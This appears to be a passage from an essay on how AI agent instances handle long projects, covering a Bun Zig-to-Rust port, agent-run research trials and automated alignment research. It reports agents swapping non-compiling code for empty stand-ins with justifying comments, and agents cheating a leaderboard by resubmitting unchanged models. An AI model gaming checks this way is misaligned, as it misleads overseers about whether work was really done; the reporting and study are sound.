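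He used about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 instances working at once. In a typical workflow, one instance wrote or fixed some code, two others looked for mistakes in it, and another fixed them. The reviewers saw the new code without the writer's reasoning, much as in the testing setup Prabaker recommended.

Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Bun's usual patterns from Zig into Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a guide of about 600 lines. Other instances then went through the whole program and listed how long each piece of data must stay in memory. Sumner read the guide and the list, then tried the process on three of Bun's 1,448 Zig files before starting on the rest.

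The port still went wrong several times. Two minutes into the full run, instances working in the same folder began to undo each other's changes, so Sumner banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, some instances replaced the parts that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the practice stopped within hours.

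Sumner merged the new version once it passed every test on all six platforms Bun supports. Anthropic has used it in Claude Code since June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy.

People have since found 19 regressions from the port, and Sumner's team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. An instance could make that kind of mistake no matter how well it knew the project.

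One of the 19, however, was a failed handoff. The code that stores long filenames needed a size setting, and the instance that translated it put in 64 as a temporary value. It left a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real number, but nobody replaced the 64, and no test caught the omission. Bun could then store about 270,000 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, and some users' projects hit the limit. The comment was accurate and in the right place, so better documentation wouldn't have helped.

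Sumner had known the code for five years and spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting the process. The port therefore resembles the arrangement in which one experienced researcher stays while the instances come and go. Gergely thinks anyone repeating the port would need an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests (*What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*).

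### Why these projects suit fresh instances

In each of these projects, somebody had already worked out what the finished program should do. The agents had GCC as a model for the C compiler and public web standards for the browser, and the new Bun had to behave like the old one.

A good set of tests replaces much of a handoff note, because a new instance can learn from it what the goal is and how much is left. Tests also let agents divide the work, since each can take a different failure. When the agents translating Bun produced about 16,000 compiler errors, Sumner's software sorted them by file and shared them out.

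Tests can also preserve what earlier programmers learned. If a test covered the strange old data that a developer in METR's trial described, an instance that deleted the line handling it would learn within minutes that it had broken something, even if nobody had ever explained the line. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and many were presumably added after something went wrong. So the instances inherited years of context, but mostly as tests rather than notes.

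Willison calls the existing tests for web browsers "the cheat code". Research projects like the one on unstable training seldom have one.

### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the original authors graded the agents' papers.

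One question was whether changes to a model's weights can be used to measure and control its personality traits. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when changes in the data make the model less accurate, but not when the changes are harmless.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, and separate credits for running experiments. It kept a research log and could give tasks to other agents. Apart from one bug in the harness, the agents did all the engineering without help. They searched the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

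The main problem was that the agents gave up on good ideas too early, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personality agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The alarm agent dropped all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that nothing inside the model could improve on existing alarms. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

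Weak judgement seems to explain most of this. The agents could ask AI reviewers for comments, and these reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, although they had time to start again and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI test that supports the same conclusion. Three leading models could keep notes on what they learned from playing a complex board game, but they had not improved after 30 attempts.

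Lost context probably did some harm as well. The agents acknowledged rules such as the page limit early on but later broke them, which Kirgis and colleagues attribute partly to compaction. The bug in the harness also forced the alarm agent to start a new session 14 times and the personality agent five times. Each time, the agent had to continue from its project files and a short summary of the error.

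Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered, because both agents failed in the same ways. This is weak evidence, since there were only two runs, on different questions. The agent with more restarts scored lower, but the gap was only one point and the scores came from different reviewers, so it is weak evidence too.

The original authors had also spent months on their questions. They said the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches, so the agents seem to have started roughly where the experts did and then failed to get much further. Nguyen already knew from experience that the signals the alarm agent tried don't work. A note saying so could have saved the agent several hours, but the agent would still have needed a better idea.

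GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's harness, had similar trouble with the alarm question. It found better data than Claude had, but spent most of its $3,000 trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly. The money ran out in just over two days.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Nobody gave a capable human newcomer the same six days, so we don't know how many of these failures a person would have avoided.

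### Ten alignment failures

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better at research where it had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had it look for ways to retrain small models that behave badly, for example by lying under pressure or agreeing with a user who is wrong. Five agents worked on each of ten such failures for up to 48 hours.

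Every attempt was a fresh session. The new instance read a survey of earlier research, a leaderboard of the team's results, and a file about what the same agent had tried in earlier sessions. It then proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, and posted the result and its code on a forum that all five agents could read. At roughly $4 an hour for each agent, 48 hours of work by five agents would cost about $960, not counting the hardware for training.

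The agents' score was based on how far each method closed the gap between the original model and a perfect one:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 60 to 70 out of 100 closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five tests, and the overall score fell to zero if the model failed to improve on any of them. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

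The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on larger models. In a longer run, 12 agents worked for a week on each of two much larger models and reduced the ten failures together.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. It also doesn't show how the agents would compare with someone who had spent months on the project, because the researchers were also new to it.

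Shared documentation seemed to help. When Chen and colleagues repeated one of the searches without the forum, so the agents couldn't read each other's results, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. Removing the survey of earlier research lowered the figure from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each version only once, so chance could explain some or all of these differences.

Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from an experienced researcher's idea, and these did no better on average than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This makes it less likely that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment failed simply because they had no expert to guide them. But the researcher's idea came from a few hours' thought, and one from someone who had spent months on the problem might have helped more.

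An instance on this kind of project needs very little accumulated context, because each experiment takes half an hour and the leaderboard shows which ideas are worth building on without anyone having to explain why. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because there would be time for far fewer experiments.

Even a leaderboard can mislead later instances. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. One resubmission reached the top three by luck, and later instances could have taken its score at face value.

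Mistakes may be much harder to spot on questions that have no reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on such questions could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A chain of instances would then pass those errors on in its notes.

### The laboratories' own figures

The AI companies probably have the best evidence, but their published figures are hard to interpret. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to judge what share that was. The figure doesn't show how much the supervisors had to tell each instance about the project.

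OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

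In those interventions, a person might have told the agent about a faulty data file, stopped a pointless experiment, or just given it access to a computer. Better notes would make the first unnecessary but probably not the second, so it would be useful to know how often each happened.

### The missing comparison

None of these cases compares fresh instances with a long-tenured researcher on the same months-long project, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison as of early October 2026. The longest software project, Cursor's migration, took just over three weeks, and no research run lasted more than a week.

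A full comparison would be slow and expensive, but Kirgis and colleagues could use their method to run a cheaper one. They could give one agent only the research question, as before, and another the authors' working notes from the first half of their project, including failed experiments. If the agent with the notes did much better, missing context would explain a good part of the failures. If it still gave up after a few small tests and answered criticism with caveats, better notes would not be enough.
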